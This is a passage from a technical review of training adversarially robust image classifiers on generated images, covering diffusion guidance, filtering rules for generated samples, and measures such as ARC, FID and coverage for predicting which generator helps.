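$$\epsilon_w=\epsilon(x_t)+w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon(x_t)\big].$$

Setting the guidance strength $w$ to 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. Higher values give images that are more typical of their class but less varied. An older method, classifier guidance, uses a separate classifier to push the image towards the class.

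Stronger guidance could help adversarial training by reducing wrong labels, or harm it by removing unusual examples. For ordinary training, weak guidance seems better. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) cites experiments with Stable Diffusion in which weaker guidance and simple prompt changes brought classifiers close to the accuracy reached with real data.

FID may be a poor way to choose the guidance strength. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the FID of CIFAR-10 images was 7.67 without guidance, 7.58 at the best strength and 7.79 at the highest strength tested. The experiments measured only image quality, so they don't show whether the strength would have mattered more to a classifier trained on the images.

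The closest evidence for adversarial training comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who used a different kind of guidance. Their theory takes two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a generator that places the centres at $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$. With $n$ labelled real examples, a linear classifier reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% if the number of generated examples $\tilde n$ satisfies

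$$\tilde n\ge\frac{288\,n}{c}\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Raising $c$, which moves the classes further apart, therefore reduces the number of samples needed. In a simulation with 100 dimensions and 10 generated samples, raising $c$ from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy from 65.6% to 76.0%. With 100 samples, the same change increased it only from 82.4% to 83.4%. If images behave the same way, guidance should help least when the generated set is large, as it usually is in adversarial training.

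For images, Ouyang and colleagues added a contrastive loss at every denoising step to push apart the classifier features of images in the same batch. They applied it to unconditional CIFAR-10 models, labelled the generated images with LaNet, and trained a WRN-28-10 three times per setting. DDIM in the table is a faster way to sample from DDPM.

| Sampler | Generated images | Robust accuracy without guidance | Robust accuracy with guidance |
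|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% |
| DDIM | 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% |
| DDIM | 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% |
| DDPM | 50,000 | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| DDPM | 200,000 | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| DDPM | 1 million | 59.03% | 59.74% |

Guidance helped in five of the six cases, by 0.14 to 0.71 points. Results for the same setting varied by up to 0.28 points between runs, so the smallest gain could easily be chance. The gains did not shrink steadily with more images, although the simulation suggests they should.

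Guidance strength made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues tested three values, each twice the last. The middle value was best for every number of images, but with a million images all three results were between 56.69% and 56.84%. Classifier-free guidance might have a larger effect, because it makes images of the same class more alike, whereas some versions of the contrastive loss push them apart.

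## Choosing which generated images to keep

A generator can produce far more images than adversarial training needs, so researchers can discard those that look least useful. Discarding them helps only a little. When Sehwag and colleagues compared selected images directly with unselected ones, selection raised robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Adding unselected DDPM images had already raised it by 3.4 to 7.2 points. The most widely used filter, which keeps the images a classifier is most confident about, has had less direct testing than the others.

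### Confidence filtering

Researchers sample five million images from the generator and run an ordinary classifier on each one. The classifier returns ten probabilities, one per class, and in the simplest version an image's score is the largest of them. Researchers then rank the images within each class by score and keep the top 100,000 from each, which leaves a balanced set of one million. If they ranked all classes together, the classes that are easiest to recognise would crowd out the others.

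Gowal et al. and Wang et al. both credit the selection method to Carmon et al., whose *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added 500,000 selected real images to adversarial training. Selection is clearly useful for web images because most of them show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 produces mostly images of those classes, so the filter has less to remove.

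In 2021, Gowal and colleagues filtered only the images from BigGAN and VDVAE. In 2023, Wang and colleagues filtered their sets of one million EDM images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They did not filter their larger sets or any of their images for TinyImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

The filter had opposite effects on the FIDs of BigGAN and VDVAE. The table adds the Inception Score, for which higher is better.

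| Generator | FID before filtering | FID after filtering | Inception Score before | Inception Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | 36.88 | 26.44 | 6.03 | 6.88 |
| BigGAN | 11.07 | 13.78 | 9.71 | 9.73 |

The filtered sets also had equal numbers of images per class, but this probably did not cause the changes. Gowal and colleagues balanced the classes of their StyleGAN2 and DDPM images too, and the FIDs of those sets stayed the same.

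The Inception Score is higher when predictions are confident, so a confidence filter should raise it almost automatically. The filter did raise VDVAE's score, and the images it kept were also closer to real photographs. BigGAN's score barely changed while its FID got worse, which fits the earlier suggestion that the filter removed variety.

These results do not show how the filter affected robustness. Gowal and colleagues did not train a classifier on unfiltered BigGAN or VDVAE images, so the filter may have raised or lowered the small gains from these generators. Wang and colleagues did not isolate the filter's effect in their main experiments either, because whenever they dropped the filter, they also changed the number of images.

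For someone who has already generated five million images, the results favor training on all of them rather than on only the best million. The larger, unfiltered set gave 0.70 points more robust accuracy. Training time is the same either way, because every epoch uses 35,000 generated images regardless of the size of the set. Over 400 epochs, training draws 14 million generated images, so it uses each image about 14 times with the smaller set and about three times with the larger one. Any gain in quality from filtering did not make up for this extra repetition. A filtered million might still beat a random million, which would matter to someone who can store or share only a small set.

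### Agreement between two classifiers

Sehwag and colleagues tested a much milder filter on DDPM images, meant to remove only those with doubtful labels. The filter used two of their three labelling classifiers, LaNet and SplitNet. They left out the third, BiT, because it was trained on ImageNet and they wanted to avoid outside data.

The filter discards an image only if the two classifiers choose different classes and both are less than 90% confident. This rule added just 0.1 points of robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues also tried confidence thresholds of 50% and 75%, which discard fewer images, and got worse results, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

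The filter also could not have removed more than 10% of the images, because the three classifiers' labels differed for at most that share. Confidence filtering removes 80%. If a similar share of EDM images have disputed labels, good classifiers agree on the labels of at least seven in eight of the images that confidence filtering discards. Confidence filtering must therefore mostly do something other than correct labels.

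### The synthetic score

Sehwag and colleagues also selected images by how real they look, ignoring their classes. They used a robust discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones even when an attacker alters them slightly. If $\sigma(x)$ is the probability it assigns to $x$ being generated, the synthetic score of an image is

$$\text{score}(x)=\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sigma(x').$$

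The minimum is the result of an attack that tries to make the image pass as real. A low score means that a tiny change is enough to fool the discriminator, so the image must already be close to real photographs. The perturbation limit here was only 0.25/255, a thirty-second of the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. (Elsewhere in the paper, an output of 1 from the discriminator stands for a real image. Keeping the lowest scores makes sense only if $\sigma$ in this formula is the probability of a generated one.)

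To test the score, Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM images by it and split them into ten groups of 600,000. They then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real training images. The lowest-scoring groups gave the most robust classifiers, beating the highest-scoring groups by up to 4 points.

The gain was much smaller when they used the score to build a full training set. They drew 15 million DDPM images and compared the 10 million with the lowest scores against 10 million chosen at random. They ran the comparison under two limits on the attack. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

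| Limit | Classifier | Robust accuracy without generated images | With 10 million random images | With the 10 million lowest scores | Gain from selection, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 55.6% | 55.7% | 0.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | WRN-34-10 | 53.1% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 0.3 |
| $\ell_2$ | ResNet-18 | 67.7% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 0.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | WRN-34-10 | 73.7% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 0.7 |

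Sehwag and colleagues summarize these results as average gains of 0.5 and 0.2 points, both under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the table shows that the 0.5-point gain is for $\ell_2$.

A gap of 4 points between the extreme groups is compatible with a gain of a few tenths. Keeping 10 of 15 million images discards only the worst third, and a random selection already contains mostly decent images. Suppose usefulness falls steadily from the best tenth to the worst, and that a mixture is as useful as the average of its parts. A random selection then sits, on average, halfway down the ranking, and the best two thirds sit a third of the way down. The difference is a sixth of the ranking, while the centres of the best and worst tenths are nine tenths apart. The expected gain is

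$$4\times\frac{1/6}{9/10}\approx 0.7\text{ points}.$$

If the rest of the images were equally good, removing the worst tenth would add about 0.4 points. The ResNet-18 gained only 0.1 points under the type of attack used in the test with ten groups. Bad images may do less harm in a mixture than the calculation assumes, because the classifier can still learn from the good ones.

By the same reasoning, keeping only the best tenth could add around 2 points. But collecting 10 million images this way would require generating 100 million. At the speed Sehwag and colleagues report for DDPM, that would take over three months on a machine with four graphics cards. Strict selection should now be much faster, because Wang and colleagues needed about 20 denoising steps per EDM image, compared with 250 for those DDPM images.

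The smaller gains may also be due to chance. Sehwag and colleagues report no repeated runs for these classifiers, and gains of 0.1 or 0.3 points are within the variation that other groups found between runs. All four gains are positive, which is mildly reassuring, but that would happen one time in 16 even if selection had no effect. Another group had also already published six million of the 15 million images, and Sehwag and colleagues sampled the other nine million with an improved method. If one batch tends to get lower scores, the selection may partly have been a choice between two samplers.

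The discriminator would also give a high score to a generated image that copied a training photograph, although the copy would add nothing to the training set. This is probably a minor problem for DDPM, because Gowal and colleagues found that its images are about as close to test photographs as to training photographs. It would matter more for a generator that memorises its training photographs.

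### Easy images and hard ones

A more basic problem with confidence filtering is that the images a classifier is surest about are usually the easy ones. An ordinary classifier might give the correct class a probability of 99.9% for a typical ship, but only 60% for a cat that looks a little like a dog. The cat lies closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small perturbation can change the classifier's answer. Adversarial training has to place that boundary, so discarding images near it could remove the most useful ones.

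But many images near the boundary are there because the generator failed. They may show something between a cat and a dog, or carry the wrong label. A filter based on confidence alone cannot distinguish a useful hard image from a bad one. The synthetic score can in principle tell them apart, since an unusual cat may still look like a real photograph. However, the score does not depend on the label, so a realistic cat labelled "dog" would pass.

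Wang and colleagues concluded that EDM produces some images that are hard to classify robustly, and that these images help the classifier. They based this on the observation that, as they added more EDM images, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. This is weak evidence, because a larger training set is harder to memorise even if its images are no harder. The larger sets were also unfiltered, so their images may well have been harder on average.

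Ouyang and colleagues more directly compared rules that favour easy images with rules that favour hard ones, using images from their guided version of DDIM. One rule keeps the images with the lowest entropy, meaning that LaNet puts nearly all of its probability on one class. This is close to confidence filtering. The other two keep the images with the largest gradients, computed from the ordinary loss in one rule and from the loss under attack in the other. These images would change a trained network's parameters the most, and they are usually ones that the network gets wrong or that are hard to classify.

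| Images kept | Robust accuracy with 50,000 images | With 200,000 images | With 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy (easy) | 53.91% | 55.79% | 56.84% |
| Largest ordinary gradient (hard) | 49.47% | 55.17% | 57.11% |
| Largest gradient under attack (hard) | 55.23% | 55.42% | 57.18% |

With a million images, both rules for choosing hard images did slightly better than the rule for choosing easy ones, by at most 0.34 points. With 200,000 images, they did slightly worse. The differences were clearly larger than chance only with 50,000 images. In that case, choosing hard images by the gradient under attack did 1.32 points better than choosing easy images, while choosing them by the ordinary gradient did 4.44 points worse.

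That loss probably occurs because mislabelled and malformed images have the largest ordinary gradients, and a small selection consists of the most extreme cases. The table includes no randomly chosen images, so it does not show whether any of the rules is better than not selecting at all.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a rule on unguided DDIM images, meant to pick those whose classes are easiest to tell apart. As they describe it, the rule adds up an image's distances to the centres of all ten classes and keeps the images with the smallest totals. That would favour images lying between the classes, the opposite of the aim. The rule gave 49.49% with 50,000 images and 56.08% with a million.

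### Which distribution would be best

Ouyang and colleagues made the generator produce more useful images by changing the sampling, rather than by discarding images afterwards. Their theory starts from the question of which distribution a generator should have if its only purpose is to make a classifier robust.

The two classes are again Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ assigns a point $x$ to the first class if $\theta^\top x$ is positive. For points of that class, $\theta^\top x$ has mean $\mu^\top\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|_2$. An attacker who can move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ can lower it by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, the limit times the sum of the absolute weights. The error rate under attack is therefore

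$$Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$.

If every coordinate of $\mu$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the best weights are all positive, and the numerator becomes $(\mu-\epsilon\mathbf{1})^\top\theta$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The error is then smallest when $\theta$ points in the direction of $\mu-\epsilon\mathbf{1}$. In this model, training amounts to averaging the points after flipping the sign of those labelled as the second class. With many generated samples, $\theta$ therefore points towards the generator's own class centre. The best generator places its classes at

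$$\pm\, c\,(\mu-\epsilon\mathbf{1}),\qquad c>0,$$

and a larger $c$ gives a lower error.

For example, let $\mu=(3,1)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. A generator that copied the real distribution perfectly would lead to a classifier with weights in the ratio 3 to 1. The best robust classifier has weights proportional to $(2.5, 0.5)$, a ratio of 5 to 1. The robust classifier relies less on the second coordinate because the attacker can cancel half of the difference between the classes there. The most useful generator's distribution therefore differs from the real one, as Deng and colleagues had already found for the special case $c=1$.

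The preference for a large $c$ means that well-separated classes are the best training data for a linear classifier built by averaging. Such a classifier doesn't benefit from hard examples, because it weights every sample equally and has only one direction to learn. Moving the classes apart makes this direction easier to find because the signal grows while the noise stays the same. A neural network has to learn a complicated boundary, and samples near it may provide information that distant ones cannot, so the preference for a large $c$ may not answer the objection to easy images.

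Confidence filtering would not have the same effect, even in the linear model, because it would keep the points furthest along the direction the labelling classifier has already learned. Keeping those points pulls the final classifier towards the labeller's mistakes.

The advantage of separation also depends on the setting. It was large in the simulation with 100 dimensions and few samples. In two dimensions, where ten samples are nearly enough, raising $c$ from 1 to 1.5 had little effect. The same increase lowered robust accuracy by 0.15 to 0.27 points when $\mu$ was at a right angle to $\mathbf{1}$.

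### Guiding the diffusion model

To apply the idea to images, Ouyang and colleagues change the noise estimate that a diffusion model makes at every step. Write $\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)$ for the model's estimate of the noise in the image $x_t$ at step $t$. The guided sampler replaces it with

$$\Delta_t=\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(x_t,x_p),$$

where $\ell$ is a contrastive loss and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The rest of the step is the same as in DDIM. The sampler subtracts the estimated noise to predict the finished image, then adds back the smaller amount of noise that belongs to the next step. The diffusion model needs no further training.

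The loss compares images by their features $f$, which come from a classifier. In its basic form, for a batch of images $x_1,\dots,x_m$, it is

$$\ell(x_a,x_p)=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(f(x_a)^\top f(x_p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\ne a}\exp\!\big(f(x_a)^\top f(x_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

The partner $x_p$ is an image that $x_a$ should resemble, for instance the same image one step earlier. Lowering the loss keeps $x_a$ similar to its partner and pushes it away from the other images in the batch. The constant $\tau$ controls how much weight the most similar images get.

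With ten classes, about a tenth of the other images in a batch belong to the same class as $x_a$, and the basic loss pushes those away too. A second version, hard negative mining, focuses on the images most easily confused with $x_a$ and corrects for those likely to share its class. Hard negative mining did best with 50,000 and 200,000 generated images, and the basic loss did best with a million. The three variants Ouyang and colleagues tested never differed by more than 0.45 points, so the choice seems to matter little.

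On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, guidance improved robust accuracy by about 0.3 points on average over six comparisons. With the plain adversarial loss, it helped in five of six cases, by 0.21 to 1.65 points, and lowered accuracy by 0.23 points in the other. The largest gain came with a million DDPM images, where robust accuracy rose from 54.17% to 55.82%. On Traffic Signs, guidance raised robust accuracy from 56.01% to 56.27%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

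Ouyang and colleagues generated images from the same noise with and without guidance, and saw that guidance sometimes made an image more colourful and sometimes changed what it showed. On CIFAR-10 a change of class does no harm, because LaNet labels the finished images. In a class-conditional model, such as the one they used for Traffic Signs, the image would keep the requested label, which would then be wrong. They do not report how often guidance changed what an image showed.

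It is also uncertain whether guidance alone produced the CIFAR-10 gains. In the main experiment, classifiers trained on guided DDIM images had clean accuracies of 83.66%, 85.71% and 86.30% for the three set sizes. In the selection experiment, classifiers trained on the lowest-entropy images had the same three accuracies. The two experiments may report the same classifiers, in which case the guided images in the main experiment had also been filtered for low entropy.

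The robust accuracies, however, are 2.45 to 3.15 points lower in the selection experiment, which used the stronger result from AutoAttack alone or AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. That is an unusually large effect for an added attack. Adding MultiTargeted changed the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' best classifier by only 0.01 points. Training on unguided images filtered by the same entropy rule would show how much of the gain comes from guidance.

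## Testing measures that predict which generator helps

The surest way to find out whether a generator helps is to adversarially train a classifier on a million of its images and measure the robust accuracy. A good measure of the images would predict the result without that training. Most of the evidence on such measures comes from the two 2021 comparisons of generators. In one, Sehwag and colleagues proposed a measure called ARC, which ranked seven generators in exactly the right order, while FID's ranking was only slightly better than random. In the other, Gowal and colleagues compared five generators, and FID's ranking had one mistake.

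### Why an ordinary discriminator does not measure distance

Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell generated images from real ones, but its accuracy barely distinguished good generators from bad ones. Accuracy should be higher the further apart the two sets of images are, but it was 98.3% even for DDPM and at least 99.6% for each of the six GANs.

The best possible accuracy, like the total variation distance, depends on how much the two distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with real points at ±2, a discriminator can perfectly separate the generated points from the real ones whether the generated points are at ±1.5 or ±1.99.

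Using a weaker discriminator does not solve the problem. A network with four convolutional layers still scored between 94.6% and 99.9%. DDPM's images were the hardest for the two-layer network mentioned earlier to recognise, but WGAN-ALP's were the easiest, even though they gave the third most robust classifier. A small network misses some differences, and those it detects may be tiny.

The distance between real and generated images matters again when an attacker may change every image by up to $\epsilon$ before the discriminator sees it. If generated images lie very close to real ones, a tiny change makes the two indistinguishable. In the example, the attacker needs to move each point by 0.25 when the generated points are at ±1.5, but by only 0.005 when they are at ±1.99.

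### Robust discrimination accuracy and ARC

Let $\sigma$ be a discriminator that outputs 1 for "real" and 0 for "generated". Its robust discrimination accuracy at perturbation size $\epsilon$ is

$$\text{Racc}_\epsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(x')=1\text{ for all }x'\in B_\epsilon(x)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\big[\sigma(x')=0\text{ for all }x'\in B_\epsilon(x)\big],$$

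where $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. An image counts only if the discriminator gives the right answer for all of them. Write $\text{Racc}^*_\epsilon$ for the accuracy of the best discriminator, which is the maximum over all $\sigma$. (The paper prints a minimum here, which must be a mistake, since its text describes the best discriminator.)

As $\epsilon$ grows, this accuracy falls towards 50%, the level of guessing. It falls quickly if the two distributions are close. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the level of guessing:

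$$\text{ARC}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})=\int_0^\infty\Big(\text{Racc}^*_\epsilon-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon.$$

A lower ARC therefore means that the generated images are closer to the real ones.

To estimate ARC, Sehwag and colleagues take a million images from a generator and hold out 10,000, which form a test set with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. For each of a series of perturbation sizes, they adversarially train a new ResNet-18 for 100 epochs to distinguish the remaining generated images from the training photographs, then measure its accuracy on the test set under attacks of the same size. They join the resulting points with straight lines to form the curve and average the results over three runs.

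The estimate of ARC can be too low if the trained network is worse than the best discriminator, or too high if the attack misses perturbations that would have fooled the network. These errors would not change the ranking of generators if they were similar for all of them.

The ARC values go up to 1.55, which is too large for perturbations measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the perturbation sizes are probably in steps of 1/255. If so, DDPM's ARC of 0.06 means that the best discriminator can be right at most 56% of the time once an attacker can change each pixel value by 1/255. If its accuracy stayed above 56% up to that point, the curve would enclose an area larger than 0.06.

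### ARC and the Wasserstein distance

ARC is a substitute for the conditional Wasserstein distance in Theorem 1. In their Theorem 2, Sehwag and colleagues relate the two. When the classes are equally common in both distributions,

$$\text{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})\ge 4\,\text{ARC}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

To prove it, pair every real image $x$ with a generated image $\hat{x}$. If the two are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, where no discriminator can tell which is which. The discriminator can beat guessing only on the other pairs, so

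$$\text{Racc}^*_\epsilon-\tfrac12\le\tfrac12\Pr\big[d(x,\hat{x})>2\epsilon\big].$$

Integrating the right side over $\epsilon$ gives a quarter of the average distance between paired images. When images are paired within each class to minimize that average, it equals the conditional Wasserstein distance.

The two sides are equal when real and generated images form concentric spheres. Suppose a single class has real images spread evenly over a sphere of radius 3 and generated images spread evenly over a sphere of radius 5 around the same centre. The best discriminator labels everything within radius 4 as real. It is always right if the attacker can move images by less than 1, half the gap between the spheres. Beyond that, the attacker can bring both kinds of image to radius 4, and accuracy drops to 50%. ARC is therefore $0.5\times1=0.5$. Every point has to move a distance of 2 to turn one sphere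 into the other, so the Wasserstein distance is 2, four times ARC.

Theorem 1 guarantees robustness when the Wasserstein distance is small, but the inequality only bounds that distance from below, so a small ARC does not show that a generator meets this condition. Suppose the real data are ten equally likely points at the integers 0 to 9, and the generated data are ten equally likely points at 1 to 10. The Wasserstein distance is 1, because no way of matching the two sets moves the points less on average than shifting each one by 1. But nine of the ten positions coincide, so the best discriminator is right only 55% of the time, and its accuracy drops to 50% once the attacker can move points by 0.5. Four times ARC is then 0.1, a tenth of the true distance.

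ARC also ignores labels. If a generator placed its points exactly at −2 and +2 but swapped the two classes, its ARC would be zero, while the conditional Wasserstein distance would be 4. The result for spheres has the same limitation, although the theorem states it for any number of classes. If one class has a real radius of 3 and a generated radius of 5, another class has the reverse, and all four spheres share a centre, ARC is zero but the conditional Wasserstein distance is 2. For the two measures to be equal, there must be a single class or the classes must be far enough apart.

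Like ARC, FID does not measure whether images match their labels. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), training a class-conditional diffusion model with as many wrong labels as correct ones raised its FID only from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10, and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. The images still looked fine but often did not match the requested class. Anyone who uses ARC or FID to choose a class-conditional generator therefore needs to check its labels separately.

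### The test on seven generators

Sehwag and colleagues tested whether ARC could predict transferred robustness, which is the robust accuracy that a ResNet-18 trained only on generated images reaches on real photographs. They compared ARC with FID, the Inception Score and the average pixel distance from a generated image to the nearest real one. They also computed a version of FID using features from LaNet, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, instead of Inception, which is trained on ImageNet. Higher is better for the Inception Score, and lower is better for the other measures.

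| Generator | Transferred robustness | ARC | FID | FID with CIFAR-10 features | Inception Score | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 0.06 | 3.17 | 0.90 | 9.46 | 9.34 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 0.32 | 2.92 | 0.55 | 10.24 | 9.42 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 1.09 | 12.96 | 5.84 | 8.34 | 10.10 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 1.19 | 11.26 | 4.52 | 8.51 | 8.96 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 1.30 | 4.30 | 0.96 | 9.17 | 9.84 |
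| NDA | 33.4% | 1.43 | 12.61 | 0.78 | 8.47 | 9.72 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 1.55 | 4.61 | 0.64 | 9.16 | 9.73 |

Only ARC ranks the generators in the correct order. The next table shows how many places off each measure ranks a generator, on average, and the measure's rank correlation with transferred robustness. The correlation is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

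| Measure | Average error in places | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0 | 1.00 |
| FID | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| Inception Score | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| FID with CIFAR-10 features | 2.6 | −0.14 |
| Random order, on average | 2.3 | 0 |

The paper's ranks for nearest-neighbour distance would give a correlation of 0.32, but they swap NDA and DiffBigGAN, whose distances differ by only 0.01.

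FID puts 8 of the 21 pairs of generators in the wrong order. The most important error is that it ranks StyleGAN ahead of DDPM, although training on DDPM's images gave a robust accuracy 8.1 points higher. FID also rates WGAN-ALP and E2GAN much worse than DiffCrBigGAN and DiffBigGAN, although classifiers trained on images from the first two were 5.9 to 11.1 points more robust.

Six of the eight pairs that FID ordered wrongly compare an unconditional generator with a class-conditional one. LaNet supplied labels only for the unconditional images, so the labels may explain some of these errors. But ARC, which like FID doesn't use labels, ordered all six pairs correctly, so the images themselves probably differ in a way that FID misses.

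Recomputing FID with features from LaNet, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, tested whether FID fails only because Inception was trained on a different dataset. The new ranking was worse, placing DiffBigGAN second even though training with its images produced the least robust classifier. LaNet and Inception are both ordinary classifiers, so both versions of FID may respond to fine patterns that a robust classifier has to ignore.

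Nearest-neighbour distance can give good scores to dull images, because a bland image close to the average of all photographs is nearer to most of them in pixel terms than another photograph would be. The measure also varies little, from 8.96 to 10.10, and E2GAN has the best value but came fourth.

### How strong is the evidence for ARC?

A random ranking of seven generators has a 1 in 5,040 chance of being completely correct, so luck alone is unlikely to explain ARC's result. But the last three places in the table are uncertain. DiffCrBigGAN, NDA and DiffBigGAN gave robust accuracies within 1.3 points of one another, and the first two differ by only 0.3 points, less than the variation Gowal and colleagues saw between identical runs. If those two swapped places, ARC's average error would rise to about 0.3 places, still far below that of any other measure.

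A more serious limitation is that the test covers one dataset and comes from the paper that proposed ARC. No other group appears to have repeated it. Three of the seven generators are versions of BigGAN, so they add less evidence than three unrelated designs would.

ARC also predicts how generators rank in robust accuracy much better than it predicts the size of the differences between them. From DDPM to StyleGAN, ARC rises by 0.26 and robust accuracy falls by 8.1 points. From StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP, ARC rises by 0.77, about three times as much, but robust accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. Someone choosing between two generators with ARCs of 0.3 and 1.1 could therefore predict which would help more, but not by how much.

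ARC also predicted fairly well which generators help ordinary training. In Sehwag and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between ARC and clean accuracy on real photographs is 0.82, compared with 0.21 for FID. ARC's main error was ranking StyleGAN above WGAN-ALP and E2GAN.

Like FID, ARC does not penalise copying. During training, no discriminator could tell copies of the training photographs from the originals, so a generator that produced such copies should have an ARC close to zero, better than DDPM's 0.06.

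### Complementarity and coverage

The nearest-neighbour comparison that Gowal and colleagues made with Inception features provides two measures that can expose copying or missing variety.

The first measure, called complementarity, is how the nearest neighbours of generated images divide among training photographs, test photographs and other generated images. Ideally, each group makes up a third. If a generator copied the training set, nearly all the neighbours would be training photographs.

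The other measure is coverage. For generated images $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_N$ and $N$ test photographs, with $N=10{,}000$, it is

$$v_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\big\{\text{nearest test photograph to }\hat{x}_i : i=1,\dots,N\big\}\Big|.$$

Even perfect samples cannot reach 100%, because several will share a nearest photograph by chance. For example, two sets of 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 give 55.6% on average.

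The table compares these measures with the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on a mix of real and generated images, using the best share of real images for each generator.

| Generator | Robust accuracy | FID | Inception Score | Coverage of test set | Coverage of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 60.73% | 3.15 | 9.50 | 49.10% | 49.07% |
| StyleGAN2 | 58.17% | 2.57 | 10.04 | 48.29% | 50.16% |
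| BigGAN | 55.99% | 13.78 | 9.73 | 39.06% | 38.86% |
| VDVAE | 55.51% | 26.44 | 6.88 | 33.76% | 34.20% |
| Gaussian | 55.37% | 117.62 | 3.64 | 12.24% | 12.36% |

FID ranks the five generators correctly except that it puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM, and its rank correlation with robust accuracy is 0.9. The Inception Score puts both StyleGAN2 and BigGAN ahead of DDPM, and its correlation is 0.7. Coverage of the test set ranks all five correctly, as does the share of generated images whose nearest neighbour is another generated image. Coverage of the training set puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM, as FID does, perhaps because StyleGAN2 has slightly memorised its training photographs.

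FID probably does better here because the five generators differ so much. Even an imprecise measure can separate blurry Gaussian samples from DDPM images. The size of the FID is still a poor guide to the benefit. VDVAE's FID is less than a quarter of the Gaussian's, but its images raised robust accuracy by only 0.14 points more than the Gaussian samples did.

The correct ordering of DDPM and StyleGAN2 by test coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their coverage differs by only 0.81 points, or 81 photographs. If each generated image were matched to a test photograph at random, coverage would vary by about 0.3 points between sets of 10,000 images, so two sets could differ by 0.8 points by chance. Gowal and colleagues repeated the calculation with features from LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look to people. They left out StyleGAN2, the most important generator to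 check, but the other four kept the same order.

If coverage is the only measure, a generator can also score well by copying its training photographs. The copies would cover about 52% of the test set, as the photographs themselves do, which is more than DDPM covers. The problem is milder with mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs. Its images have a test coverage of 45.61% and an FID of 7.71, both better than BigGAN's, but earlier work found that mixup does not improve on ordinary cropping and flipping in adversarial training with early stopping.

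Complementarity shows that the mixup images are too close to the training set. Their nearest neighbour is a training photograph in 90.34% of cases and a test photograph in only 3.91%. Both measures are needed because coverage measures how much of the real data the images reach, while complementarity measures whether they merely repeat the training set.

### Is a prediction cheaper than a trial?

FID takes little compute because it requires no training. Researchers usually calculate it from 50,000 generated images, each of which passes through Inception once. The nearest-neighbour measures of Gowal and colleagues need even fewer images. A measure that takes little compute can be useful despite some errors if it rules out the worst generators before anyone spends time on training.

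ARC takes much more compute because each point on its curve requires an adversarially trained network. Sehwag and colleagues trained each discriminator for 100 epochs of 391 steps. Their standard recipe for a robust classifier uses the same batch size and 200 epochs. If those epochs are equally long, training discriminators at only two perturbation sizes takes as much compute as training a ResNet-18 classifier on the generated images. Training each discriminator three times triples the compute, and a useful curve requires more than two points.

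The trial is also a more direct test of which generator helps, because its result reflects wrong labels, missing variety and copying as well as the distance between the images. It can use a smaller network than the final one. With the hardware and training recipe that Gowal and colleagues used, a ResNet-18 takes 22 minutes to train and a WRN-70-16 takes six hours. A small trial therefore adds about 6% to the time needed for one large run, although a small network may exaggerate the advantage of the better generator.

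Unlike a trial, ARC needs no labels, so researchers can use it to compare unconditional generators before choosing a labeller. A robust discriminator can also score individual images for selection. But if the aim is only to choose between a few generators, training a small robust classifier on each generator's samples is likely to take less compute and be more reliable.

### Other versions of FID

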